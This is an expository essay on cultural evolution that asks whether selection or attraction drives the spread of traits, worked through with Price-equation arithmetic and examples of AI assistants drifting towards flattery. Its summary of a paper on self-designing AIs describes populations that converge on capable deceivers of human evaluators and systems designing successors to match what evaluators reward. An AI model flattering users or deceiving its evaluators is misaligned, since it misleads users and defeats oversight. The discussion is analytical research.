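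In their smoking example, the attractors are at no cigarettes and 25 a day, and what selection favours is separate from both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everybody prefers to copy people who smoke 5 a day, and that the boundary between the attractors is 12. Learners start at 5 and drift down to 0, so the population ends up not smoking, although selection never favoured abstinence. If people had preferred to copy those who smoke 15 a day, everybody would have ended up at 25. In each case selection determines which attractor the population reaches, but the number of cigarettes people finally smoke depends on where the attractors are.

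The same would happen with beliefs about the moon if a society most admired some mixed theory. People would keep copying the mixture and simplifying it, and the population would converge on whichever pure belief lay on the same side of the boundary as the mixture. So Henrich and Boyd would still be right that selection determines which strong attractor a population reaches, but that doesn't mean a population always ends up with whatever selection favours.

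Whether attraction is deterministic matters more. If it is only a tendency, a few learners who observe someone who believes the moon is alive will conclude that it is a rock, and a few will make the opposite mistake. If more learners switch in one direction than in the other, these switches change the share of learners holding each belief in every generation, and they can cancel or outweigh a small copying advantage.

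Acerbi and Mesoudi find Claidière and Sperber's argument intuitively more convincing, but they doubt that models can settle the matter. Settling it would require finding out how often selection favours an attractor in real life and how noisy the transformations are. A model can show how many crossings are enough.

### A balance between two variants

Suppose a population of AI assistants has two variants, one harmful and one harmless. Selection makes the harmful variant rarer because developers copy harmful assistants less often, so each leaves a fraction *s* fewer copies than a harmless one. Attraction makes it more common because copying is imperfect, and a fraction *u* of the copies of harmless assistants turn out harmful.

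Let *h* be the harmful share. For every 1 copy that a harmless assistant leaves, a harmful one leaves 1 − *s*, so the total number of copies per assistant is

(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *s*) = 1 − *sh*

Of these, (1 − *h*)(1 − *u*) are harmless, because harmless assistants make up 1 − *h* of the population and a fraction *u* of their copies change. The harmless share in the next generation is therefore

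(1 − *h*) × (1 − *u*) ÷ (1 − *sh*)

The share stops changing when the multiplier (1 − *u*) ÷ (1 − *sh*) equals 1. This requires *sh* = *u*, or

*h* = *u*/*s*

A share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so this solution makes sense only if *u* is below *s*. If *u* is above *s*, the multiplier is below 1 whatever the harmful share is, so the harmless variant shrinks every generation until the whole population is harmful. The same happens, more slowly, if *u* and *s* are equal.

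If *u* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.2, the harmful share settles at 25 per cent. If 25 of 100 assistants are harmful, they leave 20 copies, and the 75 harmless ones leave 75, of which 3.75 turn harmful. That makes 23.75 harmful copies out of 95, which is again 25 per cent. At that share, the two terms of the Price equation are about −0.04 and +0.04, so they cancel.

If *u* is 0.3 and *s* is still 0.2, the harmful share rises towards 100 per cent. Starting from an entirely harmless population, the share is 30 per cent after one generation, 48 per cent after two and about 89 per cent after ten. Selection against the harmful variant is as strong as before, but it only slows this rise and cannot stop it.

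| Fraction of harmless copies that turn harmful (*u*) | Copying disadvantage of harmful assistants (*s*) | Final harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 100% |

The moon model resembles the first row. When nothing crosses from one variant to the other, a variant with even a tiny disadvantage eventually disappears. When crossings do occur, the outcome depends on the ratio of the two rates, and neither process decides it alone.

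The calculation assumes a large population, constant rates and no change from harmful back to harmless. In a small population, the share would vary by chance above and below 25 per cent, and the harmless variant could disappear. Because harmful variants never change back, that loss would be permanent, and a population that starts out entirely harmful would stay that way.

The outcome changes considerably if some copies of harmful assistants turn out harmless. When *u* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.2, the harmful share settles at about 67 per cent if a tenth of those copies are harmless, and at 100 per cent if none are. The rates may also change as the variants spread. For example, if users become more tolerant of flattery as more assistants flatter, the disadvantage *s* falls as *h* rises, and the harmful share may end up well above the level calculated from the starting rates.

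The formula also assumes that each copy has a single parent, but Henrich and Boyd's second model does not. In that model, learners mistake one belief for the other 20 per cent of the time, in both directions. If each learner observed one person, these errors would quickly push both beliefs towards half the population. But each learner observes ten people and adopts the belief that seems most common among them. Most individual mistakes are then outvoted, so the population's error rate falls to about 2 per cent when nearly everyone holds the same belief. Populations that start different can stay different, and a belief whose holders are twice as successful spreads readily. So a high rate of error in individual copying does not by itself show that *u* is high for the population. However, following the majority also protects a harmful variant once it is common.

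### Traditions that build up and collapse

In the two-variant balance, a single step separates the good variant from the bad one, but many skills and techniques take several steps to build. In Mesoudi's second model, selection favours long sequences of improvements while transformation undoes them.

The model has one trait, X, that people find intuitive but that brings no benefit. Mesoudi's example is blood-letting. Three lines of better treatments lead away from X. They might stand for herbal medicine, conventional drugs and surgery, and each has five levels that people must learn in order. Benefits increase with each level, and in the runs Mesoudi presents, the third line is the best at every level. Each person copies either the most successful member of the group or a random one, and then often slips a level back towards X. Occasionally somebody moves a level forward instead, which is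 how improvements arise.

Mesoudi ran this with three groups of ten people. With transformation alone, all three groups settled on X. Chance improvements soon vanished because nobody preferred to copy them. With selection alone, each group climbed to the top of a different line. When Mesoudi added a little migration, people carried the best line from group to group, and all three groups reached its highest level.

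When selection and transformation act together, the groups don't settle. A tradition builds up for a while and then reverts to X, and a later one in the same group may follow a different line. Mesoudi reports this in a footnote, without figures for how long the traditions last, but the result still differs from a steady 25 per cent. Which process seems to decide the outcome depends on when one looks, because selection seems to control a group near the top of a line, and transformation seems to control the same group when it is back at X.

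The small size of the groups probably contributes to the collapses. If only two people in ten know the highest level and nobody copies them accurately in one step, the group loses that level and someone has to rediscover it. Henrich and Boyd's third model makes the role of numbers explicit. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, but the typical copy falls short by an amount *a*. Copies also vary by chance, with a spread *b*, so a few learners turn out better than the expert. If there are *N* learners, the change in average skill at each step is

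change = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

The logarithm appears because the best of many lucky attempts is further ahead than the best of a few, but each tenfold increase in the number of learners adds only the same fixed amount. (The 0.577 is a constant from the model's probability distribution.) With invented values of 7 for *a* and 1 for *b*, average skill falls by about 1.8 at each step among 100 learners and rises by about 0.5 among 1,000, even though selection and the tendency of copies to fall short are the same in both cases. The break-even point is a little over 600 learners.

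Henrich has used this result to argue that a sudden fall in population led to a long loss of technology in Tasmania. In the formula, random variation in copying helps raise skill because it gives selection differences to act on, while a consistent shortfall lowers skill. Reducing both by the same proportion would not change whether skill rises or falls, because the break-even number depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*.

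### AI systems that design their successors

In these models, the way copies change is a fixed feature of the learners. This is not true of AI systems that design their own successors, because each new design may be better or worse at designing. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) adapts a standard model from biology to this case.

The biological model assigns each type *m* a fitness *f*. A table called the transition matrix, *Q*, gives the probability that a parent of type *m* has offspring of type *n*. To find the number of type *n* in the next generation, one multiplies each type's current number by its fitness and its probability of producing *n*, then adds the results. The balance between harmful and harmless assistants is the simplest case, with two types. Harmless assistants have fitness 1, harmful ones have fitness 1 − *s*, and *Q* contains the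 chance *u* that a copy of a harmless assistant turns harmful.

For self-designing AI, the types are programs, and *Q* gives the probability that one program will propose another as its successor. Harris treats *Q* as beyond human control, since a program does whatever it does when somebody runs it, so transformation is in effect up to the AI systems. People do control selection, because fitness, *f*, is the amount of computing resources they allocate to a program's descendants. They might base that allocation on how well a program performs other tasks, or on their own judgement after talking to it.

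Biological mutations are mostly small, random and roughly reversible, but a single round of redesign could change nearly everything about an AI system. Harris assumes that the same program never appears twice, so the population moves outward along the branches of an endless tree rather than around a fixed list of types.

Fitness can fall even if people keep giving more resources to better systems. Suppose that each program designs exactly one successor, which always performs 10 per cent worse than its designer. If people allocate resources by performance, fitness falls from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81 and approaches zero. People fully control *f*, but each generation contains only one design, so they have nothing to select among.

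Even when there are alternatives, the fittest program now may not have the most descendants later. Imagine that program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A has twice as many descendants as B. After three, B has 2.25 for every 2 of A's, and it goes on to take over. Harris calls the long-run growth rate of a program's descendants its lineage exponent, which here is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. To choose well, people would need to know how good a program's designs will be as well as how good the program is.

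A trait can also spread when programs without it design successors that have it. Harris calls this immigration and notes that a trait's growth depends partly on it. Blunt assistants that tend to design flattering ones would keep producing them even if people gave flattering assistants few resources. Immigration plays the same role as *u* in the two-variant balance, but it can change with every new design.

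Harris then looks for conditions under which fitness must rise. One candidate, η-preservation, is that every program has a fixed minimum probability, η, of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. The long-run growth factor is then at least η times the highest fitness that the population can reach. But this does not ensure that average fitness converges, let alone to its maximum. If η is 0.1 and the highest fitness is 2, the guaranteed growth factor is only 0.2, because a lineage could lose nine tenths of its best designs in every generation.

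The stronger condition, "η-locking", roughly requires every AI to have at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, Harris proves that the population's fitness converges on its highest reachable value. To see why, suppose that a program with a fitness of 2 has a one-in-ten chance of starting a locked line. It loses nine tenths of its descendants to other designs only once, and the locked tenth then doubles every generation. A rival lineage that starts ten times larger and grows by a factor of 1.9 per generation would stay ahead for 44 generations and then fall behind permanently.

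The locking condition restores selection's control by restoring faithful inheritance. The deterministic attractors in the moon model have a similar effect, since a lineage that starts on one side of the boundary can never cross it. In both models, selection decides the outcome because some lineages stop changing in the respects that matter. It is an open question whether AI systems would satisfy the locking condition. A program might satisfy it if it sometimes proposes an exact working equivalent of itself, but might not if it always tries to improve on itself. Even with locking, the highest fitness the population can reach depends on which programs the AI systems are able and likely to design.

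High fitness is not necessarily good for people. Harris considers a case in which an AI's resources depend on both its real usefulness and its success at deceiving human evaluators. If each adds to fitness, evolution favours both, so a population can converge on maximum fitness and be full of capable deceivers. Harris provisionally suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement.

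Harris proves these results from a set of assumptions but does not test those assumptions on any population of real AI systems. The model leaves out communication between AIs, and its programs cannot change how they design successors in response to other AIs or to what people do. The second omission could matter a great deal because if an AI learned what its evaluators reward and designed its successors to match, *Q* would depend on *f*. People could then no longer change the selection rule without also changing the designs available to them.

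## Does the answer depend on what counts as the trait and the individual?

Anyone who models copying must first decide what to count. Henrich and Boyd counted people and gave each of them one belief about the moon, while Harris counted programs. People who study real populations face the same decision, which can determine whether a change looks like selection or attraction.

In an example from Acerbi and Mesoudi, person A holds three ideas, X, Y and Z. Person B learns X and Y from A unchanged but never picks up Z. If the ideas are the individuals, X and Y each left a faithful copy and Z left none, which is selection against Z. If the people are the individuals, A has one descendant, who holds a different set of ideas, so the change is a transformation.

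Both descriptions fit the Price equation. Z's share of the ideas falls from 1/3 to 0, and the selection term is −1/3. The share of people who hold Z falls from 1 to 0. There is only one parent, so there can be no selection among parents, and the transmission term accounts for the whole change of −1. The two totals differ because the first is an average over ideas and the second is over people.

The same thing can happen when a developer copies a system prompt. Suppose a prompt tells an assistant to be brief, name its sources and correct users who are wrong, and a second developer copies only the first two instructions. An investigator who counts instructions will find selection against the third, while one who counts whole prompts will find that the prompt changed as it was copied.

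Acerbi and Mesoudi find this ambiguity in an experiment by Mesoudi and colleagues, in which people passed several stories together along chains. The social stories stayed largely intact, while the non-social ones almost disappeared, with little distortion of what remained. The result resembles selection if the unit is the story, although nobody deliberately chose among the stories and their survival probably depended on what participants remembered. It resembles attraction if the unit is the person, because people at the start of a chain had a mixture of stories and those at the end had mostly social ones. Acerbi and Mesoudi conclude that neither unit is the correct one.

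### The grain of description

The choice of trait matters as much as the choice of individual. Acerbi and Mesoudi return to *Cinderella*, which usually serves as an example of a story that every teller reconstructs. If the trait is the basic plot, in which a girl's stepfamily oppresses her and she marries a prince, tellers pass it on unchanged. If the trait is the exact sentences, tellers change it constantly, for example by calling the girl "sad" instead of "unhappy". But if someone shortens the story using only words from the version she heard, one could say she passed on some words faithfully and dropped the rest.

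This last description is finer than the others, but it also treats each word as an individual, like the ideas X, Y and Z. If the individual had still been the story as a whole, a finer description could only have revealed more changes.

*Fidelity and the grain problem in cultural evolution* (Charbonneau and Bourrat, 2021) defines the grain of description as how precisely a researcher measures variation. An archaeologist might record whether an arrowhead has a notch in its base, what shape the notch is, or how deep it is relative to the arrowhead's length. A copy that is faithful at a fine grain is also faithful at a coarser one, but a copy that is faithful at a coarse grain may not be faithful at a finer one. For example, a potter who reproduces the exact shade carnelian has also reproduced red, but could have reproduced red by using scarlet.

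Charbonneau and Bourrat imagine learners whose versions of a trait form a bell curve around the version they observed. When the researcher divides the possible versions into five classes, a randomly chosen learner matches the original 33 per cent of the time. The figure rises to 68 per cent with three classes and to 95 per cent when the researcher records only whether the trait is present, even though the learners behave identically in all three cases.

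The grain at which a trait is measured can also change the terms of the Price equation. In history A, selection accounted for 0.15 of the rise in the average flattery score and transmission for 0.05. If the laboratory instead records only whether a model scores above 0.5, two of the four parents and three of the four descendants count as flattering. Every descendant is on the same side of 0.5 as its parent, so the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for the whole rise from 50 to 75 per cent. If the threshold is 0.1, every model in both generations counts as flattering and there is no change to explain.

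Henrich and Boyd's moon result also depends on how finely a researcher describes the trait, because their learners copy perfectly only if the researcher ignores everything about a belief except which side of the boundary it is on.

Researchers can abuse the freedom to choose how finely they describe a trait. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has defended the view that culture consists of memes, units that people copy faithfully, using pasta as one example. Lasagne and ravioli differ in shape, ingredients and preparation, but people who learn to make either have learned to make pasta. Charbonneau and Bourrat object that no evidence could count against a general claim of faithful copying defended in this way, because whenever copies differ, one can always find a coarser description under which they match. A sceptic could also deny that copying is ever faithful by describing items so finely that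 each one is unique. An AI company could likewise claim that an assistant's character had survived an update by describing that character only as "helpful".

Biologists can avoid this problem. According to Bourrat and Charbonneau (2022), organisms pass on genotypes, and the mapping from genotypes to traits gives biologists a privileged grain of description. Culture has no equivalent. Acerbi and Mesoudi illustrate the difficulty with lasagne. A written recipe might serve as the genotype and the finished dish as the phenotype, but people also reproduce a lasagne they tasted at a friend's house without seeing the recipe.

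When someone copies a model file exactly, the model's parameters could play the role of genes as the units of inheritance. But fine-tuning may change a large share of the parameters very slightly, so a parameter-by-parameter comparison would count the child as an unfaithful copy even if it behaves just like its parent. In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's outputs and receives none of its parameters.

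Since no grain is privileged, the purpose of a study has to determine which one to use. Charbonneau and Bourrat give the example of research on how dairy farming and the ability to digest milk evolved together. Researchers can often ignore how farmers keep and milk their animals, because the relevant fact is whether adults consume milk. But sometimes they need to distinguish milk from cheese and yogurt, which contain less lactose. Similarly, a study of whether flattery gives users false information would have to separate praise from agreement with factual errors, while a study of tone might not.

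How broadly a trait is defined can also change which question we ask about its success. Acerbi and Mesoudi suggest that attraction explains why undead beings in general are popular, because these beings combine familiar features with a few surprising ones that people remember. But attraction doesn't explain why Dracula is more popular than other undead beings, so they use selection to explain that.

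### The dispute over content bias

Researchers can agree on what the individual is and how finely to define the trait, yet still disagree about selection because they disagree about what fitness is. The main example is content bias, such as parents' liking for a particular baby name. Mesoudi counts content bias as selection, but Boyd and Richerson reserve "selection" for cases in which people attract more learners because of a trait they have.

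Lewens explains the narrower usage with two herds of deer. In the first, predators catch slow deer more often, so fast deer leave more offspring. Offspring inherit their parents' speed, so the herd becomes faster through natural selection. The second herd has no predators, and its fast and slow deer have equally many offspring. This herd also becomes faster, because a quirk of inheritance means that both kinds tend to have fast offspring. Biologists would not usually call this change selection, since fast deer are no fitter than slow ones. They would attribute it to biased transmission.

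Lewens then imagines two methods of making a kayak, A and B. The people who use them have the same standing and attract the same number of learners, but learners find B easier to understand and remember. On Boyd and Richerson's definition, B spreads through transmission bias, not selection. If learners later prefer a still better method C to B, and then D to C, kayaks can keep improving without any selection in this sense.

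An invented example shows how the sizes of the selection and transmission terms depend on what counts as the individual. Five kayak-makers use method A and five use method B. Twenty learners each watch one maker from each group, so every maker has four observers. Fourteen learners adopt B and six adopt A, which raises B's share from 50 to 70 per cent. If the methods are the individuals, each use of B leaves 2.8 copies on average and each use of A leaves 1.2. The selection term is then 0.2, and the transmission term is zero because every copy is faithful. If the kayak-makers are the individuals and each learner counts as half a descendant of each maker watched, all ten makers have the same fitness, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term is 0.2.

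The answer for the deer also depends on what counts as the individual. The quirk of inheritance in the second herd could be meiotic drive, in which one version of a gene gets into more than half of a parent's eggs or sperm. That version leaves more copies than the other, so if we count genes instead of deer, there is selection in the second herd too.

Lewens thinks Mesoudi's broader usage may come from the view that only selection can produce a good fit between a tool and its purpose. Anyone who holds this view must define selection broadly enough to include repeated choices of better kayaks. Otherwise, there is no drawback to keeping selection and biased transmission separate.

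Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's definition is arguably broader still, because it measures cultural selection by how quickly people accept a trait. Lewens imagines a way of pressing several computer keys at once that is so obvious that everybody discovers it alone as computers spread. People accept the trick quickly, so its spread could count as strong selection even though nobody learned it from anybody else. Lewens does not regard any of these definitions as the right one, and sees no harm in having several if authors make clear which they are using.

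### Is reinforcement learning selection?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This case matters because developers use it to shape how assistants behave, and because it is unclear whether the answers or the models count as the individuals.

Suppose a model comments on poems, and 30 per cent of its comments flatter the poet while 70 per cent are blunt. People who score the comments prefer flattery, and one training update multiplies the odds of a flattering comment by 1.56. The odds rise from about 0.43 (0.3 ÷ 0.7) to about 0.67, so 40 per cent of comments (0.67 ÷ 1.67) are now flattering.

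One can get the same result by treating the comments as organisms. Let flattering comments have a fitness of 1.56 and blunt ones a fitness of 1. Average fitness is then 0.3 × 1.56 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.168. If *q* is the share of flattering comments,

new *q* = *q* × fitness of flattering comments ÷ average fitness

= 0.3 × 1.56 ÷ 1.168 ≈ 0.40

This is the replicator equation for separate generations, in which a variant's new share is its old share times its relative fitness. Henrich and Boyd's formula for the spread of belief in the rock has the same form, with 1.05 in place of 1.56.

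If comments are the individuals, the update is selection among them, and that selection accounts for the whole rise of 0.1. If models are the individuals, a single model changed slightly, so there was nothing to select among and the rise belongs to the transmission term. The word "descendant" is also rather strained for comments, because the updated model writes new comments instead of copying its old ones, using parameters that the old comments and their scores helped to change.

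*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) applies one law to both populations and single models. In the law's simplest form, the change in a trait is a "metric" multiplied by a "force". For a population under selection, the metric is how much the trait varies and the force is how steeply fitness rises with the trait. In history A, the variance of the flattery scores is 0.05 and relative fitness rises by 3 for each unit of flattery, so the selection term is 0.15. For a single model, the force is how steeply performance rises as a parameter changes, and the metric can be a step size that the developer chooses. With a slope of 3 and a step size of 0.05, the parameter also moves by 0.15, although there is no population. The full law adds terms for noise and for other influences, such as momentum from earlier updates.

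This does not show that training a model is a form of natural selection. Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. He shows, for example, that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, also has the replicator form. Hypotheses take the place of organisms, although they do not reproduce, and how well each one predicts the data takes the place of fitness.

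Frank also defines relative fitness as a variant's new share divided by its old one, which he calls tautological. On this definition, any variant that becomes more common has a relative fitness above 1, whatever the cause. Suppose that instead of multiplying the odds, an update turned one in seven blunt comments into flattering ones. The flattering share would again rise from 30 to 40 per cent, and flattery would still have a relative fitness of 1.33.

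But the two update rules would affect other models differently. If 60 per cent of a model's comments were flattering, multiplying the odds by 1.56 would raise the share to about 70 per cent, while converting one in seven blunt comments would raise it to about 66 per cent. If none were flattering, multiplication would leave the share at zero, while conversion would raise it to 14 per cent. Whatever we call the two rules, it is a factual question which one is closer to a given training method.

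Real training probably does not follow either rule exactly, because a model uses the same parameters for many kinds of answer. Suppose people score only comments on poems, but the model also becomes more flattering about business plans. Selection among comments on business plans can't explain this change, because nobody scored them. Even someone who treats answers as the individuals would need another explanation.

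The length of the time step also affects how much of a change counts as selection and how much as transmission. Suppose that a released model gives flattering answers 30 per cent of the time. Its developer trains two candidates to replace it, one that flatters 30 per cent of the time and one that flatters 50 per cent of the time, and releases the second. If we measure from one release to the next, one parent has one descendant, so transmission accounts for the whole rise of 20 percentage points. If we treat training and the choice of candidate as separate stages, training raises the average to 40 per cent, a transmission term of 10 points, and the developer's choice adds a selection term of 10 points.

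### Is the distinction only verbal?

If the same update can be selection or transformation depending on what one counts as the individuals, the trait and the time step, it is fair to say that the question "selection or attraction?" is about words when nobody has specified them. Charbonneau and Bourrat argue that a claim of faithful copying is incomplete until someone specifies the grain, and the same is true of a claim that flattery spread by selection.

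Suppose an investigator counts released models as the individuals, measures how often they flatter in response to a fixed list of questions, and compares each release with the next. These decisions determine, before any data are collected, that reinforcement learning between releases is part of transmission, as is the developer's choice between two unreleased candidates. They also rule out selection within a company's line of models if the company always replaces its only model with a single successor.

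Defining the trait and the individual does not settle whether flattering models leave more descendants than blunt ones, whether descendants tend to flatter more than their parents, or how large either effect is. Nor does it settle whether a blunter parent would have had an equally flattering child after the same training. These questions have factual answers, so if two investigators who use the same definitions disagree about one of them, at least one investigator is wrong.

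Some descriptions are also more informative than others. The two-stage figures for the candidates add up to the 0.2 rise in flattery between releases, but someone who knows only the rise cannot work out that the developer rejected a less flattering candidate.

An experiment by Flynn and Smith, which Acerbi and Mesoudi describe, shows that fidelity can vary for reasons unrelated to the researcher's choice of grain. Adults watched someone retrieve a reward from a box using a series of actions, only the last two of which were necessary. When the experimenter gave the demonstration, participants tended to copy every action, even if the box was transparent and they could see that some did nothing. When another participant gave it, they left out the useless actions if the box was transparent but still copied them if it was opaque. The trait was the same set of actions throughout, so the difference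 in copying came from who gave the demonstration and whether the box was transparent.

The dispute over kayaks is much closer to being purely verbal. Even if Mesoudi agreed with Boyd and Richerson about whom each learner watched and which method each learner adopted, they would still disagree about whether to call the result selection, and further observation of the learners would not settle that disagreement.

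Population size may provide a factual test for telling attraction from selection. Acerbi suggests in *A continuum of fidelity and selection* that culture may depend less on population size where people tend to transform what they learn in the same direction, and he thinks some evidence supports this. In the model where everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, average skill fell among 100 learners and rose among 1,000. But if a quarter of blunt assistants' copies come out flattering, the expected rise in flattery is the same in both populations. The test is far from decisive, because selection between two common variants also depends little on population size.

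Morin's study of Renaissance portraits is a real case that remains unresolved. Portraits in which the sitter looks straight at the viewer became more common over time. According to Acerbi and Mesoudi, this happened because new generations of painters preferred the style more strongly, not because individual painters moved towards it during their careers. The new painters may have developed this preference as apprentices, either by changing their teachers' style towards a gaze that people naturally find attractive, or by copying mainly from the most popular paintings, in which the sitter tended to look straight ahead. Morin suspects a combination, and Acerbi and Mesoudi think more detailed data on individual painters might separate the two.

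## Can a record of trait frequencies tell selection from attraction?

Historians can count how many sitters look straight at the viewer in each decade of Renaissance portraits, but they seldom know which painter learned from which. Much of the evidence on how traits spread likewise consists of a trait's share at a series of dates, and an investigator has to infer the process that produced those shares. Identifiability is the question of whether data of a given kind, if free of errors, could show which explanation is right.

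Let *p* be the share of AI assistants that flatter. Under selection, a flattering assistant leaves 1 + *s* copies for every one that a blunt assistant leaves, and all copies are faithful:

new *p* = *p*(1 + *s*) ÷ (1 + *sp*)

Under attraction, all assistants leave the same number of copies, and a fraction *m* of the blunt assistants' copies come out flattering:

new *p* = *p* + *m*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a record shows the flattering share rising from 20 to 30 per cent in one generation. Selection alone produces this rise if *s* is 0.71, and attraction alone produces it if *m* is 0.125. The two can also produce it together. If *s* is 0.3, selection raises the share to 24.5 per cent, and attraction with an *m* of 0.07 then raises it to 30 per cent.

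Infinitely many other combinations fit the record, because it gives only one equation for two unknowns. In some of them, selection works against flattery. If flattering assistants leave a fifth fewer copies than blunt ones, selection cuts their share to 16.7 per cent, but an *m* of 0.16 then raises it to 30 per cent. So the rise does not show that developers preferred flattering assistants, or even that they were indifferent to flattery.

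### Longer records

One might hope that more dates would help. They don't, if *s* and *m* can change from one generation to the next. Take any two successive shares, *p* and a higher share *p*′, both above 0 and below 100 per cent. Rearranging the two formulas gives

*s* = (*p*′ − *p*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*′))

*m* = (*p*′ − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

*s* is always positive and finite, and *m* is always between 0 and 1, so both values are possible. An investigator can repeat the calculation for every step of the record, so either selection alone or attraction alone can fit any rising series exactly. The table shows these calculations for an invented record of 20, 30, 45 and 60 per cent.

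| Rise in the flattering share | *s*, if selection acts alone | *m*, if attraction acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 0.71 | 0.125 |
| 30% to 45% | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| 45% to 60% | 0.83 | 0.27 |

Someone who believed in selection would conclude that developers' preference for flattering assistants grew and then eased slightly, while someone who believed in attraction would conclude that the bias in copying more than doubled. Both accounts fit the record perfectly, but this is no evidence for either, because both would have fitted any other rising record just as well. They would also fit a falling record, as selection against flattery or attraction towards bluntness.

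Rates can change over time in practice. Crema, Kandler and Shennan (2016), in *Revealing patterns of cultural transmission from frequency data*, studied the decorative motifs on Neolithic pottery from western Germany. No fixed way of copying reproduced the record, so they concluded that the way people copied must have varied. Constant rates are, if anything, less likely for chatbots, because developers change training data and methods between releases, and users' tastes change too.

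### Constant rates and the shape of the curve

If the rates do stay constant, the two processes produce curves of different shapes. Selection produces an S-shaped curve because it is slow at first, when there are few flattering assistants to copy, and slow at the end, when there are few blunt ones left to replace. Attraction acts on the blunt assistants, which are most numerous at the start, so its curve rises fastest at the start and gradually levels off, a shape researchers call r-shaped.

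In the invented record, the share rises from 20 per cent to 30, 45 and then 60. A constant *s* of 0.8 gives 31, 45 and 59 per cent, all within about a point of the record. A constant *m* of 0.2 gives 36, 49 and 59 per cent, which is 6 points too high at the second date. If the rates are assumed to be constant, selection is the better explanation.

Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, built a much larger argument on this difference. He drew on a literature of over 3,000 studies of how new practices spread, most of which report S-shaped curves. In a classic example, hybrid corn took nine years to reach 20 per cent of farmers in two Iowa communities and only six more to reach 99 per cent.

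Henrich compared two models. In the first, individual learning, people judge a new practice from their own experience and switch if the evidence is clear enough. If nobody switches back by mistake, his formula is the same as the attraction formula, with *m* as the chance of switching. In the second, biased cultural transmission, which he notes others call cultural selection, people compare themselves with somebody else and may adopt that person's practice. The gain at each step is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which produces an S-curve. He concluded that biased transmission is the main force in changing human behaviour.

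He also combined the two processes. The order in which they are applied slightly changes the results (in the rise from 20 to 30 per cent, *m* would be 0.06 instead of 0.07 if attraction came first), so he let only a small part of the population update at any moment. With no switching back and both processes operating equally often, the combined curve is S-shaped whenever *s* is greater than *m*.

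An S-curve is therefore compatible with a good deal of attraction. If *s* is 0.3 and *m* is 0.07, the combined curve is S-shaped and steepest at about 38 per cent. But attraction contributes *m*(1 − *p*) at each moment and selection contributes *sp*(1 − *p*), so attraction contributes more until *p* reaches *m*/*s*, or about 23 per cent. Someone who attributed the curve to selection would be wrong about the rise up to that point.

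An S-curve does not require selection. Hoppitt and colleagues (2010), in *The effect of task structure on diffusion dynamics*, show that people or animals who learn entirely on their own can produce one if the task has several steps. They were studying how to recognise learning from others, but the same mathematics applies to attraction. Suppose that in each generation copying turns a quarter of blunt assistants effusive and a quarter of effusive ones flattering. If all assistants begin blunt, the flattering share over the next eight generations is 0, 6, 16, 26, 37, 47, 56 and 63 per cent. The rise speeds up and then slows down, although no assistant leaves more copies than any other.

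The shape also changes if the rate of learning grows over time. Hoppitt and colleagues give the example of animals that gradually lose their fear of an unfamiliar object. In a population of assistants, a training bias that grew stronger with each release would change the shape in the same way.

Mesoudi gives another reason to distrust curve shapes, since individuals may differ in how strongly they transform what they copy. This worry seems overstated for a trait that takes a single step. Hoppitt and colleagues found that variation in the rate of learning has little effect on the curve, which stays r-shaped. The quickest learners change first, leaving the slower ones, so the rise slows even more. Differences between individuals matter more when the trait takes several steps.

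Investigators can also make the opposite mistake, because the second half of an S-curve looks like an r-curve. If *s* is 0.8 and nobody measures flattery until its share is 59 per cent, the next figures are 72, 83 and 89 per cent, a steadily slowing rise. This is a serious problem for studying chatbots if people start measuring a trait only once it is common enough to annoy them.

A record that starts from zero would be more informative, since selection cannot make flattery more common until at least one assistant flatters. But a sample can show zero when the true frequency is higher. If 1 per cent of assistants flatter, a random sample of 100 will contain no flatterers more than a third of the time. And even a true zero shows only that something other than selection produced the first flatterer. That could have been a single random copying error, and selection could account for all the change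 that followed.

Sampling error also obscures the rest of the curve. With 100 assistants at each date, the standard error of a share between 30 and 60 per cent is about 5 percentage points. The two constant-rate curves for the invented record are never much more than 5 points apart, so a sample of that size could hardly distinguish them. Larger samples would help, but not if a company has made only four or five comparable releases, because that is too few points to show the curve's shape, let alone to check that the rates stayed constant.

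### Equifinality

Researchers who study culture call it *equifinality* when different mechanisms, or different starting points, lead to the same result. *Equifinality in empirical studies of cultural transmission* (2018) treats S-shaped curves as one example and argues that equifinality is possible in every empirical study in the field, including controlled experiments. It adds that equifinality is not always a problem if the aim is to predict cultural change. That is true as long as the mechanisms keep producing the same result. The constant-rate curves for the invented record meet at 59 per cent, but one generation later the selection curve is at 72 per cent and the attraction curve at 67.

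Kandler and Powell (2018), in *Generative inference for cultural evolution*, recommend a method that population geneticists already use. The investigator simulates several ways of copying and discards those whose results do not match the real data. Often more than one remains. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* describes a similar aim, which is to rule out the scenarios that probably did not produce the data instead of finding the one that did.

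This aim is more modest but still useful. With large samples, the invented record would rule out constant attraction, but not constant selection, a mixture of the two or attraction that grew stronger. An investigator could then look for outside evidence on whichever of these remained plausible, such as whether the company had changed its training between releases.

Omissions from the record can matter as much as the method. *Analysing Cultural Frequency Data* (Kandler and Crema, 2019) describes a study of first names in South Australia. The complete list was inconsistent with neutral copying, in which parents pick names at random in proportion to how common they are. When the researchers removed every name with fewer than five bearers, the remaining data became consistent with it. Anyone who had only the popular names would have concluded, wrongly, that parents had no preferences. A list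 of AI models that omits the ones nobody used could mislead in the same way.

### Population size and the violin

As Acerbi suggested, population size can help tell selection from attraction without relying on the curve's shape. Mesoudi tested its effect in his first model, where newcomers copy either the person with the highest value or a random person, then alter the value they copied, with or without a bias toward higher values. Everyone started near 10 on the scale of 0 to 100, and he measured how long the average took to reach 95.

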